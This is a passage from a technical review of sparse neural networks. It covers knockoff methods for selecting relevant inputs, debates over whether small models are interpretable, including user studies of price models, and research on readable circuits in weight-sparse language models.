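The pair's own weights therefore determine whether the original input scores higher than its knockoff, and the later layers affect only the size of the difference. If the original's weight is 0.8, the knockoff's is 0.2 and wⱼ is 0.5, then W is 0.25 × (0.64 − 0.04) = 0.15.

Multiplying weights leaves out the activation functions between them. Two ReLU units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but the products of the weights along the two paths are 1 and −1, so they cancel and the score is zero even though the output depends on x. This can reduce power, but it does not increase false selections, because the same factor multiplies the knockoff copy's score.

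Lu and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples with 50 to 3,000 inputs and set a target FDR of 20%. The linear task had 30 relevant inputs. The curved task had 10, and its outcome depended on the cube of their weighted sum. Each table cell gives the FDR and then the power, both averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Inputs | DeepPINK, linear | Ordinary network, linear | DeepPINK, curved | Ordinary network, curved |
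|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5%; 100% | 15%; 100% | 13%; 98% | 17%; 89% |
| 400 | 2%; 97% | 29%; 95% | 2%; 100% | 0%; 0% |
| 1,000 | 2%; 97% | 1%; 40% | 7%; 100% | 4%; 16% |
| 3,000 | 5%; 97% | 11%; 43% | 5%; 100% | 5%; 31% |

DeepPINK's power was at least 95% in every setting, including those not in the table, and its FDR never exceeded 13%. Lu and colleagues write that the ordinary network also kept to the target FDR, but its FDR reached 29% in one setting. The excess could be due to chance, since there were only 20 repetitions, or to estimating the input distribution from the data. The inputs were also fairly easy to separate, because neighbouring ones had a correlation of about −0.4 and other pairs were uncorrelated.

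They also applied DeepPINK to mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs. For amprenavir, it selected 18 mutations, all on a separate list of mutations associated with treatment by that class of drug.

### Scoring weights by the penalty they survive

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, train a network with many strengths of the L1 penalty and score each weight by the largest strength at which it is still nonzero. Barber and Candès had already used this score for the lasso.

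In a network, each input has several first-layer weights, so the one-layer filter adds up the penalties up to which they survive. If an input's three weights survive up to penalties of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its total is 0.8. If its copy's total is 0.5, W is +0.8, the larger of the two totals. W is negative only when the copy's total is larger. A multi-layer filter also multiplies each total by a product of the network's weight matrices. Since the selections vary between training runs, Liao and colleagues add a voting step that repeats the training, typically ten times, and keeps inputs selected in at least half the runs.

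They present the filters as controlling the FDR but give no proof, and they describe their simulations as empirical evidence, not a guarantee. The standard proof doesn't cover these filters because their threshold omits the 1 and their copies reproduce the correlations between inputs but not necessarily the full distribution. A tie also counts as a win for the original, whereas Barber and Candès score ties as zero. The voting step would need its own proof.

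One comparison used 100 normally distributed inputs, 33 of them relevant, and a target false selection rate of 10%. The one-layer filter with voting selected 26 relevant inputs and no irrelevant ones. Combining votes from both filters, with a lower cut-off of one quarter, raised this to 32, still with no irrelevant ones. The original linear method found four relevant inputs, and DeepPINK selected three inputs, two of them irrelevant. These last two lists are too short for the rule with the 1, which requires at least ten selections, so the rival methods must have run without it too. The comparison gives only one list per method, too few to estimate an average rate of false selections.

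Skewed inputs caused more errors. With the same 10% target, the measured FDR reached 22% for chi-square inputs and 30% for Gamma inputs. Liao and colleagues suggest that their knockoff copies may be inadequate for such distributions. The exact figures need caution, because the setting that produced the 30% is described as having 200 relevant inputs out of only 150, which is impossible.

The test on real data used 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumours and a target of 1%. The rule with the 1 needs at least 100 selections to meet this target, so it could not have selected anything from 30 inputs. Without the 1, a list from 30 inputs can meet the target only if no copy wins by the threshold or more. Even with perfect copies, such a list can include almost one irrelevant input on average, and one false selection in a list of seven is 14%.

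The filters selected between two and 21 measurements. The one-layer filter with voting selected seven, which gave 98.25% accuracy, while the multi-layer filter with voting selected two, which gave 79.8%. The two lists shared only one measurement. The list of seven includes both the largest radius and the largest perimeter, which carry nearly the same information if the nuclei are roughly round. Using knockoffs on the same data with a target of 20%, Gyawali and colleagues selected three measurements from their best single network but 17 after averaging many networks. Nobody knows which of these lists has the fewest false selections.

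### What the guarantee requires

Candès and colleagues say that their method requires the researcher to know how the inputs are distributed, rather than how the outcome depends on them. Its guarantee limits false selections for any number of examples, whereas selection consistency describes what happens as the data grow. But the guarantee is weaker than consistency, because it does not ensure that the method finds the relevant inputs.

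The coin-toss argument requires only that exchanging an input with its copy also exchanges their scores. The network can therefore be over-parameterised, badly trained or unable to represent the true function, and its weights do not need to be identifiable. Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) prove in *Knockoffs for the Mass* that this exchange of scores can hold on average over random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They point out that even a poor classifier keeps the FDR under control, although it may find few relevant inputs.

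An incorrect model of the inputs is much more damaging. Roquero Gimenez and colleagues generated 30 inputs from a mixture of three correlated Gaussian distributions. Ten inputs were relevant, ten were irrelevant but correlated with the relevant ones, and ten were independent noise. With a target FDR of 20%, copies based on a three-part mixture gave 18%, but copies based on a single Gaussian gave 56%. Pooling the three groups hid most of the correlations, so the copies of the correlated irrelevant inputs scored close to zero, while the originals scored much higher and were often wrongly selected.

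Assuming that the input distribution is known is most reasonable when researchers control the inputs, as in some genetic experiments, or have many extra input measurements without recorded outcomes. Small errors in the distribution may do little harm. But a study of 5,000 genes in 300 patients would have to estimate about 12.5 million correlations, and even those would not describe the full distribution unless the genes were jointly Gaussian.

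### Correlated inputs and random copies

Strong correlations reduce power because they force the copies to resemble the originals. If two Gaussian inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and are equally correlated with their own copies, the correlation between each input and its copy must be at least 0.8. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.99, that minimum rises to 0.98, so even a relevant input can easily score lower than its copy.

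*Asymptotically Optimal Knockoff Statistics via the Masked Likelihood Ratio* (Spector and Fithian, 2024) reports an extreme case in HIV data from about 750 samples. The mutation P90.M strongly predicted resistance to the drug indinavir, but its correlation with its copy was above 99%. The lasso selected the copy, which gave P90.M a negative difference that was one of the two largest in magnitude in the data. At a target of 5%, a single negative difference that ranks this high raises the minimum number of selected inputs from 20 to 40, and the method selected nothing.

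Sparsity contributed to this failure, because the lasso tends to keep only one of two near-copies. Spector and Fithian score each pair by how confidently one can tell which member is the original, so near-identical pairs score close to zero. They still could not select P90.M, but they selected 22 other mutations. Designing the copies to be easier to distinguish from the originals also helps. Across 16 drugs, the new score led to nearly ten times as many selections as the lasso scores when both used the original type of copy. With the easier-to-distinguish copies, it led to only about 5% more than the better lasso score.

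The copies are random, so generating them again can change the selection even if the data and network stay the same. Suppose exactly ten inputs are relevant, they always have the ten largest differences, and each independently beats its copy in 95% of draws. At a target of 10%, the method must select at least ten inputs or none. All ten relevant inputs beat their copies in about 60% of draws, and in nearly all the other draws the method selects nothing. The voting step used by Liao and colleagues repeats only the training, so it does not address this problem. Gyawali and colleagues used five copies of each input on their real data, partly for stability. Using several copies also lowers the minimum selection, to two inputs with five copies and a target of 10%.

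### What weight sparsity adds

Valid copies control the FDR whatever the score, so the guarantee does not require sparse weights. Roquero Gimenez and colleagues scored inputs in fully connected networks by measuring how much accuracy fell when they replaced an input with its copy. Sparse weights could still increase power, but the experiments with DeepPINK and the L1 filters do not isolate that effect. Lu and colleagues attribute DeepPINK's advantage to its pairing layer, and Liao and colleagues change the score, the architecture and the voting together. A direct test would use the same copies and threshold for a sparse and a dense network, then compare the number of relevant inputs selected with each.

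The evidence for assuming that few inputs matter is better. Spector and Fithian use a spike-and-slab prior that includes or excludes each input, in a model that sums a separate curve for each one. In simulations with 200 inputs, 60 relevant, this model had the highest power of the practical methods for all four curve shapes tested, ahead of DeepPINK and a random forest. However, the model was not a neural network, and the simulations favoured it because the true functions were also sums of separate curves.

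Inclusion probabilities from a sparse Bayesian neural network could also serve as scores. If the knockoff copies were valid, errors in those probabilities would reduce power but would not raise the FDR above the target.

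## Whether a model with few inputs or weights is understandable

Even if a model selects only relevant inputs, people may not be able to understand the model. Whether they can depends partly on what they want to do. A physicist may want a mechanism that explains why a formula holds, while someone refused a loan wants the reasons for that decision. Murdoch and colleagues call a model simulatable if its intended reader can reason through the whole calculation, from any input to the output, and modular if the reader can interpret a meaningful part of it separately. The idea of modularity also motivates the search for circuits in sparse language models.

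In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues credit Zachary Lipton (2016) with pointing out that researchers often conflate such notions. They argue that researchers cannot measure interpretability directly and can only change something about a model, such as its number of inputs, and measure what people can then do with it.

### The case for small models

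The usual argument for sparsity starts from the limits of human memory. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013) cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The limit is less strict for a model on paper, because the reader doesn't have to hold all of it in mind, but a short model is still quicker to work through.

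Doctors already use models of this size. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

Murdoch and colleagues describe a seven-rule model for the same condition, which its designers derived from the records of 12,586 patients. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. For a patient over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, the first rule gives a 58.9% risk of a stroke within a year. A 65-year-old with none of the listed conditions reaches the sixth rule, which gives a 4.6% risk.

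Some sparse neural networks are small enough that anyone with a calculator could reproduce their output. The breast cancer networks of Høyheim and colleagues, for example, typically had four or five weights. But the same group's digit classifier had roughly 890. At five seconds per multiplication, one image could take well over an hour, which is too long for the network to count as simulatable.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a prominent defender of models that people can inspect directly. The main alternative is to train a complicated model and then calculate explanations of its predictions. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) object in *Improving Decision Sparsity* that such explanations may not be faithful to the model. A model that is a short formula avoids this problem because people can read the formula itself.

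Ustun and colleagues also question the belief that a model must lose accuracy to become interpretable. Their method, SLIM, produces scoring systems like CHADS₂ by minimising

share of examples misclassified + C₀ · (number of nonzero coefficients) + C₁ · Σⱼ |λⱼ|

The coefficients λⱼ can take only values that the researcher allows, such as small whole numbers. If C₀ is 0.01, an input stays in the model only if it reduces the share of errors by more than one percentage point. The last term is tiny and only breaks ties. For example, it favours x₁ + x₂ over 2x₁ + 2x₂, which has the same sign and so classifies every example the same way.

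Ustun and colleagues report that SLIM is as accurate as leading statistical methods. Murdoch and colleagues caution that restricting a model's form can reduce its accuracy, and say that this approach works best when the true relationship is fairly simple.

Ustun and colleagues write that "sparsity only constitutes a single aspect of interpretability." They also want coefficients that are easy to compare, so they use whole numbers, and they want the signs to match what experts expect. Correlated inputs often produce unexpected signs. One of the apartment-price models that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which a reader could easily mistake for an error. The coefficient was negative because the model already had separate inputs for bedrooms and bathrooms.

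### Three inputs in a tangled formula

A model can have few inputs and few weights and still be hard to follow. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, discuss a formula that Fuhg and colleagues obtained from a sparse neural network. It gives the energy stored in a stretched elastic material from three inputs. J is the material's volume relative to its unstretched volume, and I₁ and I₂ summarise how far it has stretched. With s(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), the formula becomes a network with four hidden units:

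h₁ = s(−1.356 I₂)

h₂ = s(0.755 I₁)

h₃ = s(0.135 I₁ − 0.319 I₂ − 0.329 J)

energy = 0.398 J + 3.095 s(1.314 h₁ + 0.515 h₂ + 1.874 h₃) − 6.686

The network has only ten weights, so a patient person could calculate its output for any example. But it is much harder to see from the formula how the energy depends on J. In the unstretched material, the slope of the energy with respect to J is about −0.09, so slightly increasing J alone would lower the energy. In a block stretched to twice its length in one direction, the slope is about +0.29, so the same change would raise it.

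Additive networks avoid such tangles by keeping the inputs apart until the final sum:

prediction = c₁g₁(x₁) + c₂g₂(x₂) + …

Each g is a curve that part of the network learns from a single input. *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee* (Ledent and Liu, 2025) describes a version, SparXnet, that selects a small number of these curves. A reader can plot each curve to see the effect of its input at every value, even if the network behind it has thousands of weights. This kind of understanding therefore depends on having few inputs and a simple way of combining them, and doesn't require sparse weights. Ledent and Liu also prove a bound on the error for new data that depends only logarithmically on the number of candidate inputs. The bound concerns predictions, so it doesn't show that the selected inputs are the relevant ones.

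Murdoch and colleagues describe an additive model that researchers built from data on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die. The model had 46 inputs, as well as terms for pairs of inputs, but the researchers could examine it one term at a time. They found a dangerous pattern, in which the model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The data contained this pattern because patients with asthma had received aggressive care, which had kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given these patients low priority.

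In this case, forcing coefficients to have the expected sign would have removed the dangerous term, but it would also have hidden the evidence that treatment had distorted the data.

Additive models cannot represent a product such as x₁x₂ without a term for that pair, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs. Correlated inputs also make the curves ambiguous. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the outcome equals x₁, the model can fit perfectly with the terms x₁ and 0, but also with 2x₁ and −x₂. In the second version, x₂ appears to lower the outcome.

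### Whether sparsity reveals a mechanism

Rowan and Doostan argue that researchers who use machine learning to discover scientific equations tend to confuse sparsity with interpretability. All 16 papers in their comparison associate the two. Eight of the papers also use "interpretability" to mean transparency, or how easily a reader can see how a formula behaves over a wide range of inputs. Only two also use it to mean mechanism, the physical meaning of the formula.

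Under their own definition, a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, such as the conservation of energy, or if it supplies an empirical component of a model derived this way, such as the stiffness of a particular material.

They use a thought experiment about a beam to argue that sparsity is not sufficient. One end of the beam is fixed, and a force F moves the other end by a distance u. A sparse regression method finds

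u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

with both coefficients positive. An engineer would recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam becoming stiffer as it bends further. The engineer would also distrust the formula for forces above λ₁/(2λ₂), where it predicts that pushing harder moves the beam less.

Now suppose F is the hours a student studies and u is their test result. The formula is just as short, but its terms no longer have an obvious meaning, and it is unclear where the formula stops being valid. The engineer's understanding came from knowing mechanics, and the short formula only made that knowledge easy to apply. Similarly, Kepler's laws of planetary motion were simple and accurate, but Kepler did not know why they held. Newton derived them from his theory of gravity only about 70 years later.

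The beam example is a convincing argument about mechanisms. It doesn't show that sparsity is useless for other purposes, because anyone can still use the formula to calculate a student's predicted result.

The argument that sparsity is not necessary for interpretability is weaker. Rowan and Doostan's counterexample is the stretched-material formula. They agree that nobody can interpret it by inspection, but they consider it interpretable because it has a clear role in mechanics, relating deformation to stored energy. They say that even a dense neural network would be interpretable if it had this role.

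But the role comes from the labels on the inputs and the output, which are the same before and after training. By this standard, two networks that predict very different energies for the same deformation are equally interpretable. The example shows that we can know the purpose of a network that isn't sparse, but not that we can know what it has learned.

Rowan and Doostan do see one scientific advantage in sparsity, which is that scientists are more likely to find a derivation for a short formula than for a deep network, as Newton did for Kepler's laws. They doubt that this helps with empirical relations such as the stretched-material formula, which scientists measure rather than derive. Their definition is also meant for the physical sciences. A biologist who selects 50 genes usually has no comparable basic laws from which to derive the model, so even a very short list would rarely count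 as interpretable under this definition.

### Few reasons for one decision

People affected by a decision may not need to understand the whole model. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how many inputs it takes to explain a single decision, a property called decision sparsity. The sparse explanation value is the smallest number of a person's inputs that must be replaced with reference values to reverse the decision. The reference values can be, for example, the averages for people who received the opposite decision.

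Suppose a lender rejects applicants with a positive risk score. The score is the sum of 20 terms, one per input, which are all zero for a reference applicant. One applicant's lack of credit history adds 5 and each of the other 19 inputs subtracts 0.2, so the score is 5 − 3.8 = 1.2. Replacing only the credit history with the reference applicant's changes the score to −3.8 and reverses the decision, so an explanation of the rejection needs only one input, although the model uses 20.

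Real models often behave similarly. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that explaining a prediction took between 1.29 and 1.74 changes on average for four ordinary classifiers. For a small neural network, it took 1.58. Predictions on credit data from the company FICO took about four changes on average.

They also counted in the opposite direction, starting from the reference and adding the person's own values until the model gave the same decision as it did for that person. On an income dataset, a linear model with 88% of its coefficients at zero needed an average of 1.95 values. Linear models they trained specifically to lower this number needed only one value for each person, even though none of their coefficients were zero, so a model doesn't have to be sparse to have sparse explanations.

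These numbers depend on the reference as well as the model. In the second method, if the reference person's score is just below the threshold, almost any unfavourable input can push it over. The formula that Sun, Chen and colleagues derive for linear models confirms this, because the region where explanations need two or more inputs shrinks to nothing as the reference approaches the threshold. So an average of one can mean that the typical person is a borderline case, not that each decision has one clear reason.

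A short explanation can also be unrealistic. Sun, Wang and Rudin give the example of a 21-year-old with a three-year credit history. This applicant might be told that a 15-year history would have changed the decision, but that would require having had credit since the age of six. They therefore group the people who received the opposite decision into clusters and compare each applicant with the centre of the nearest cluster. This usually makes the comparison more realistic, but a closer reference can require more changes.

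Some reasons for a prediction are of little use to the person it concerns, because that person can't act on them. Sun, Chen and colleagues excluded age and sex from explanations of a linear model's predictions of criminal reoffending. For 34% of the people the model classified as likely to reoffend, no change to the remaining inputs could reverse the prediction. Retraining the model reduced this share to 3% and the average number of changes needed from 3.2 to 1.3, but accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

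These explanations can involve large changes, whereas the exact coefficients of a ReLU network describe small ones. Neither kind describes the whole model. The decisive input may differ between applicants, so an auditor looking for discrimination, or a biologist looking for relevant genes, would still need to examine many decisions or the full model. Both papers also acknowledge that inputs can affect each other, which may make it impossible to change one alone in real life.

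### Testing small models on people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether models with few inputs and visible coefficients help people. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 online workers, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others used one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's coefficients. A separate group had no model.

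The researchers designed the two models to give the same rounded predictions for the typical apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. Every participant could see all eight facts about each apartment, even when the model used only two.

After practising on 10 apartments, participants estimated the prices of 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had unusual layouts. One, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted $1.5 million, which was clearly too high.

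The table shows the average results. The first two columns of figures cover the ten typical apartments.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's prediction | Own estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight inputs, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $1.38 million |
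| Two inputs, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight inputs, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $1.25 million |

People simulated the small, visible model best, as the researchers had expected. But their guesses were wrong by $132,000 on average, about 11% of the average selling price, although the calculation takes only a few multiplications and additions. The group that saw eight coefficients did worst, even worse than people who saw no coefficients. Eight inputs are within Miller's range of five to nine, so a model can be within that limit and still be too complicated for most people to simulate.

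Being able to simulate the model did not make people rely on it more. Their estimates for the typical apartments were about as far from the predictions of the small, visible model as from those of the large, hidden one. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw them stayed closer to the inflated prediction. The other unusual apartment was real, so the researchers could compare the estimates with its selling price. People who saw the coefficients were less accurate than people who used the model with its coefficients hidden, and people without any model were the most accurate.

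The second experiment, with 750 new participants, lowered the prices to typical US levels and produced much the same results. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, then had a chance to revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

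Someone who changes their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The small, visible model again had no significant advantage over the large, hidden one, but this time visible coefficients did not make people worse at correcting mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the unusual layouts, and that making an estimate first had encouraged them to look more carefully. They tested this with 800 more participants, some of whom saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated predictions than people who could not. This difference was not significant among people who saw the warning. The result supports their explanation, though they did not measure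 attention directly.

These experiments involved members of the public and linear models. A sparse neural network with curved effects would probably be harder to simulate than the two-input model, but the researchers did not test one. We can't infer from the comparison between two and eight inputs how much it helps to reduce 5,000 genes to 50. And people who saw the two-input model knew that it left out six of the facts they were shown, which may have made them less willing to follow it.

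Experts may not do much better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020), which found that data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools. One of the tools fits additive models, which show the effect of each input separately, so even trained users can misread such models.

Visible models may be more useful to people who study them before anyone relies on them than to people who use them to make decisions. In an earlier version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they designed the unusual apartments by looking at the coefficients, which made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The researchers who noticed the asthma pattern were also examining a model, not using it to treat patients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who decide one case at a time be asked for their own estimate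 first and shown the coefficients only on request.

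## What has been found inside networks with few weights

A network with thousands of weights is too large for anyone to work through, so researchers look for parts they can understand. They study what the network's units and connections compute rather than which inputs it uses. An internal feature is a concept that part of the network represents, such as "this text is inside quotation marks", and a circuit is a small part of the network that carries out one identifiable task. Finding circuits is different from selecting inputs. For example, deleting weights from a language model does not rule out particular words, because the model applies the same weights at every position in a text.

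### Pruned image networks

The first studies examined image networks after ordinary pruning. A method called network dissection counts the hidden units that respond to a concept people recognise. In 2019, researchers applied it to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at increasing levels of pruning. Pruning did not make more units interpretable. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until so few weights were left that the network's accuracy began to fall.

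Another group drew the whole calculation of a sparse network as a graph of additions, multiplications and activation functions. Their network classified MNIST digits and had two hidden layers of 32 units each. They pruned it from 26,432 weights to 539, which left it 90.5% accurate. The graph still had 963 vertices and 1,173 edges, and they found it difficult to learn anything from it.

They got a clearer diagram by keeping more weights. A hidden unit's first-layer weights can be shown as a small image, with one coloured dot per pixel, which is readable even if none of the weights are zero. The group therefore pruned only the two later layers. The network kept about 95% of its weights and was 93.5% accurate, yet the drawing for each digit now fitted into one diagram. The diagram showed that the score for the digit 2 was constant, so the network output "2" whenever the other nine scores were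 low enough.

The drawings did not work for convolutional networks, where a single weight can produce many connections in the graph. One such network had only 187 weights left in its four layers, but the graph for a single digit had 1,659 vertices.

### Training a language model with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights sparse during training, so the network had to learn to compute with few connections. Their models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, called channels, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the layers between them process each token separately.

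The models were trained on Python code, and most had eight layers and 2,048 channels. After each training step, the program kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first and usually reduced the number it kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A table that predicts each token from the one before it stayed dense, so that common pairs did not have to be stored in the sparse weights.

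Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they divided the model into nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A pruning program learned which nodes to keep by minimising

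task loss + k · (number of nodes kept)

where k sets the price of a node. The program fixed every deleted node at its average value over the training text, a procedure called mean ablation. It usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. When Gao and colleagues deleted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed. This test is more informative than running the circuit alone, because the pruning program had selected the circuit for its ability to do the task alone.

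### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds positively to both kinds of opening quotation mark, so it detects quotes. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two types.

An attention unit, or head, in a later layer combines the two signals. A head multiplies a number from the current token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key. It then averages a third number from those earlier tokens, the value, giving more weight to tokens with a large product. Here the quote detector supplies the key, the quote type supplies the value, and the query is always the same positive number. The head therefore gives most weight to the opening quote and copies its type to the current token. A positive result makes a closing double quote more likely, and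 a negative result makes a closing single quote more likely.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without any examples of the task. The other 32 edges are a reason for caution, since the same neurons and channels may also be part of other computations. Only some of the nodes kept a single meaning across the whole training text.

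### Counting brackets

In another task, the model must decide whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. Two are correct if the list is inside another list. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold and makes two brackets more likely if the average is high enough.

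An average is an unreliable way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.08. In a text of 20 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives an average of 0.10 and a flat list with one gives 0.05, so the circuit classifies both correctly. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the circuit should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

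Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full, unpruned model, and it did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. The sparse model's failures are the best evidence that the researchers had understood something real about it, because their explanation predicted mistakes that were not used in the pruning.

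This explanation is also less complete than the one for the quotation circuit. The six channels it covers have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the researchers left out another 59 neurons and attention channels with 1,217 edges. They removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

### The cost of sparse training

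Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits in this way. They chose these three because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. For the other tasks, the evidence is mainly circuit size, which they call "only a proxy for interpretability". In the more complex tasks, a concept was often spread over several nodes that also did other things.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting code. Making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave both smaller circuits and more accurate predictions. However, the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

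The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to interpret the most capable models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its channels and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. They tried this on only two tasks and describe the results as preliminary.

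### Whether the circuits match the model

A pruned circuit can do a task well without working the way the full model does. Suppose two nodes add 5 and −5 to an answer's score. They cancel in the full model, but a circuit that keeps only the first node raises the score by 5. A pruning program that searches for small, accurate circuits may find many such circuits.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for circuits in two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the third gave a mixed result. But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about ten for choosing between "he" and "she".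 Some nodes also responded to different things after pruning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.

The clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every example used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore produce the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model completed 81% of sentences correctly when both people had the same gender, so it must have mostly used the correct rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of these gave the correct pronoun almost no probability in same-gender sentences, so they used the wrong rule.

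Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, which produced smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful, so the results do not transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits. They also cast doubt on the pruning program rather than on sparse training. That doubt applies less to the bracket explanation than to the sixteenfold reduction in size, because the explanation's predictions held in the unpruned model. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not meet the strictest tests of faithfulness. One such test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other texts, which is harder to pass than mean ablation.

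### Pruning after training

Pruning an existing model would take much less compute than training a sparse one. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning also gives simpler circuits, using a transformer that classifies images. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class, and compared circuits that did so equally well. The average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model, and between 15.6% and 15.9% after the main pruning method had removed 70% or 90% of the weights.

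The pruned circuits had about three and nine times fewer weights, but removing 70% or 90% of the weights everywhere would by itself leave about three or ten times fewer. The reduction is therefore not evidence of how the model makes its decisions. The same effect could explain part of OpenAI's sixteenfold difference, which counts edges. It cannot easily explain the result of Drori's replication, which counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks.

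Zhang also checked that the circuits contain what each class depends on. Pruning 70% of the weights without retraining made the model much worse at some classes. Restoring the deleted weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can learn a calculation that relies on a few connections, whereas pruning only removes connections from a calculation already learned with dense weights. Testing this would require training the same image model with sparse weights from the start.

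Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, found another way to use an existing model. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This creates a new set of units between A and B, each with few incoming and outgoing connections. Circuits made of these units needed fewer edges than circuits from rival methods to reach the same task performance. The method worked on a model with 27 billion weights, although the researchers replaced only one matrix there. In GPT-2 Small, a much smaller language model, they replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices. Unlike pruning, this method replaces the model's original units, which may be why the circuits shrink.

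### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of training text.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules, written as short Python programs. One rule, for example, says that a weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from". To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and calculated

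recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

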